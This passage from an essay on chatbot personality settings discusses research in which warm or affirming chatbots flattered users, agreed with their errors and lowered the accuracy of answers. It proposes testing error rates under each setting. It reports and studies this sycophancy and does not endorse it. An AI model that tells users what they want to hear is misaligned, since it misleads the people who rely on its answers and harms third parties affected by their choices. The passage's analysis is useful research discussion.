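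The case against letting users choose a chatbot's personality rests on evidence that people can like one that serves them badly. In the *Science* experiments, affirmation made people surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated the affirming chatbot higher. Some of the harm also fell on the other person in the quarrel, who had no say over the chatbot's settings, and this weakens the argument that users' choices should be respected.

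Much of this disagreement depends on what the user has chosen. Someone who turns up the warmth has asked for kinder wording, not for approval of a bad plan. If a company can provide kinder wording without the approval, it can respect the choice and avoid most of the harm from false agreement. Some risk would remain, because relationship-seeking chatbots slightly increased the share of people who wanted a chatbot more while liking it less, though those chatbots went well beyond a friendly tone.

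The harder case is a person who wants agreement itself. Sometimes this is harmless, as when a nervous speaker asks for a pep talk five minutes before going on stage. The speaker knows what they are getting, and it is too late to change the speech. A person who asks whether to stop taking a medicine may want agreement just as much, but they are relying on the answer to be true. Giving the warning and then respecting the decision, as the Spec does, suits both cases better than a general rule for or against comfort.

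People may also disapprove of their own habits, as many who donated their chat histories to Cheng and colleagues did. This is a reason for companies to show people how they use a chatbot and let them set limits, but it doesn't entitle companies to overrule them. For example, someone could ask the chatbot to raise objections to any plan that involves quitting a job, and it could keep doing so even if the person later sounds impatient.

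The warm persona on Agnes AI led people to exchange more messages, so a company may profit from the warmth it defends as the user's choice. The defence may still be right, but the profit motive is a reason to ask for evidence that users understand what they are choosing. Adapting the chatbot automatically needs more justification than offering a setting, because users who never asked for a more agreeable chatbot have not consented to one.

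### Whether tone can change while accuracy stays fixed

Several results suggest that a chatbot can change its tone without changing its answers. NAVI's friendly and direct versions gave the same route. Vennemeyer and colleagues increased a model's praise with little effect on its agreement with errors. Zhao and colleagues found that their Democrat versions affirmed people more warmly than the Republican ones but judged people's behaviour more critically. They concluded that emotional accommodation and judgement can be separated.

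Other results show that the two often change together. Training models on warmer replies made them less accurate, and the steering vector that made Llama friendlier also made it more sycophantic.

The answer may therefore depend on how a company builds the setting. Asking for warmth from the start gives the model more chances to leave out a serious warning. The company could instead have the model write a plain answer first and then adjust the wording, with a check that every fact and objection is still there. This would cost more, and the check would also have to catch subtler changes, such as moving the warning to the end.

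Testing a finished setting is much easier than finding out what users want. A company could ask the same questions under every personality and compare the error rates. The test could include questions from users who are sad or mistaken, since warm training increased errors most in those cases. If the plain setting got 20% of answers wrong, about 6,300 questions per setting would be enough to detect a two-point difference 80% of the time. A model can answer that many in a few hours. Publishing the results beside the menu would let users see whether the model makes more errors with a warmer personality.

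Even if the warm and plain settings had the same error rate, the warm one could be less safe because users might believe more of its mistakes. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people were more likely to adopt a wrong answer when it came from a warm chatbot.
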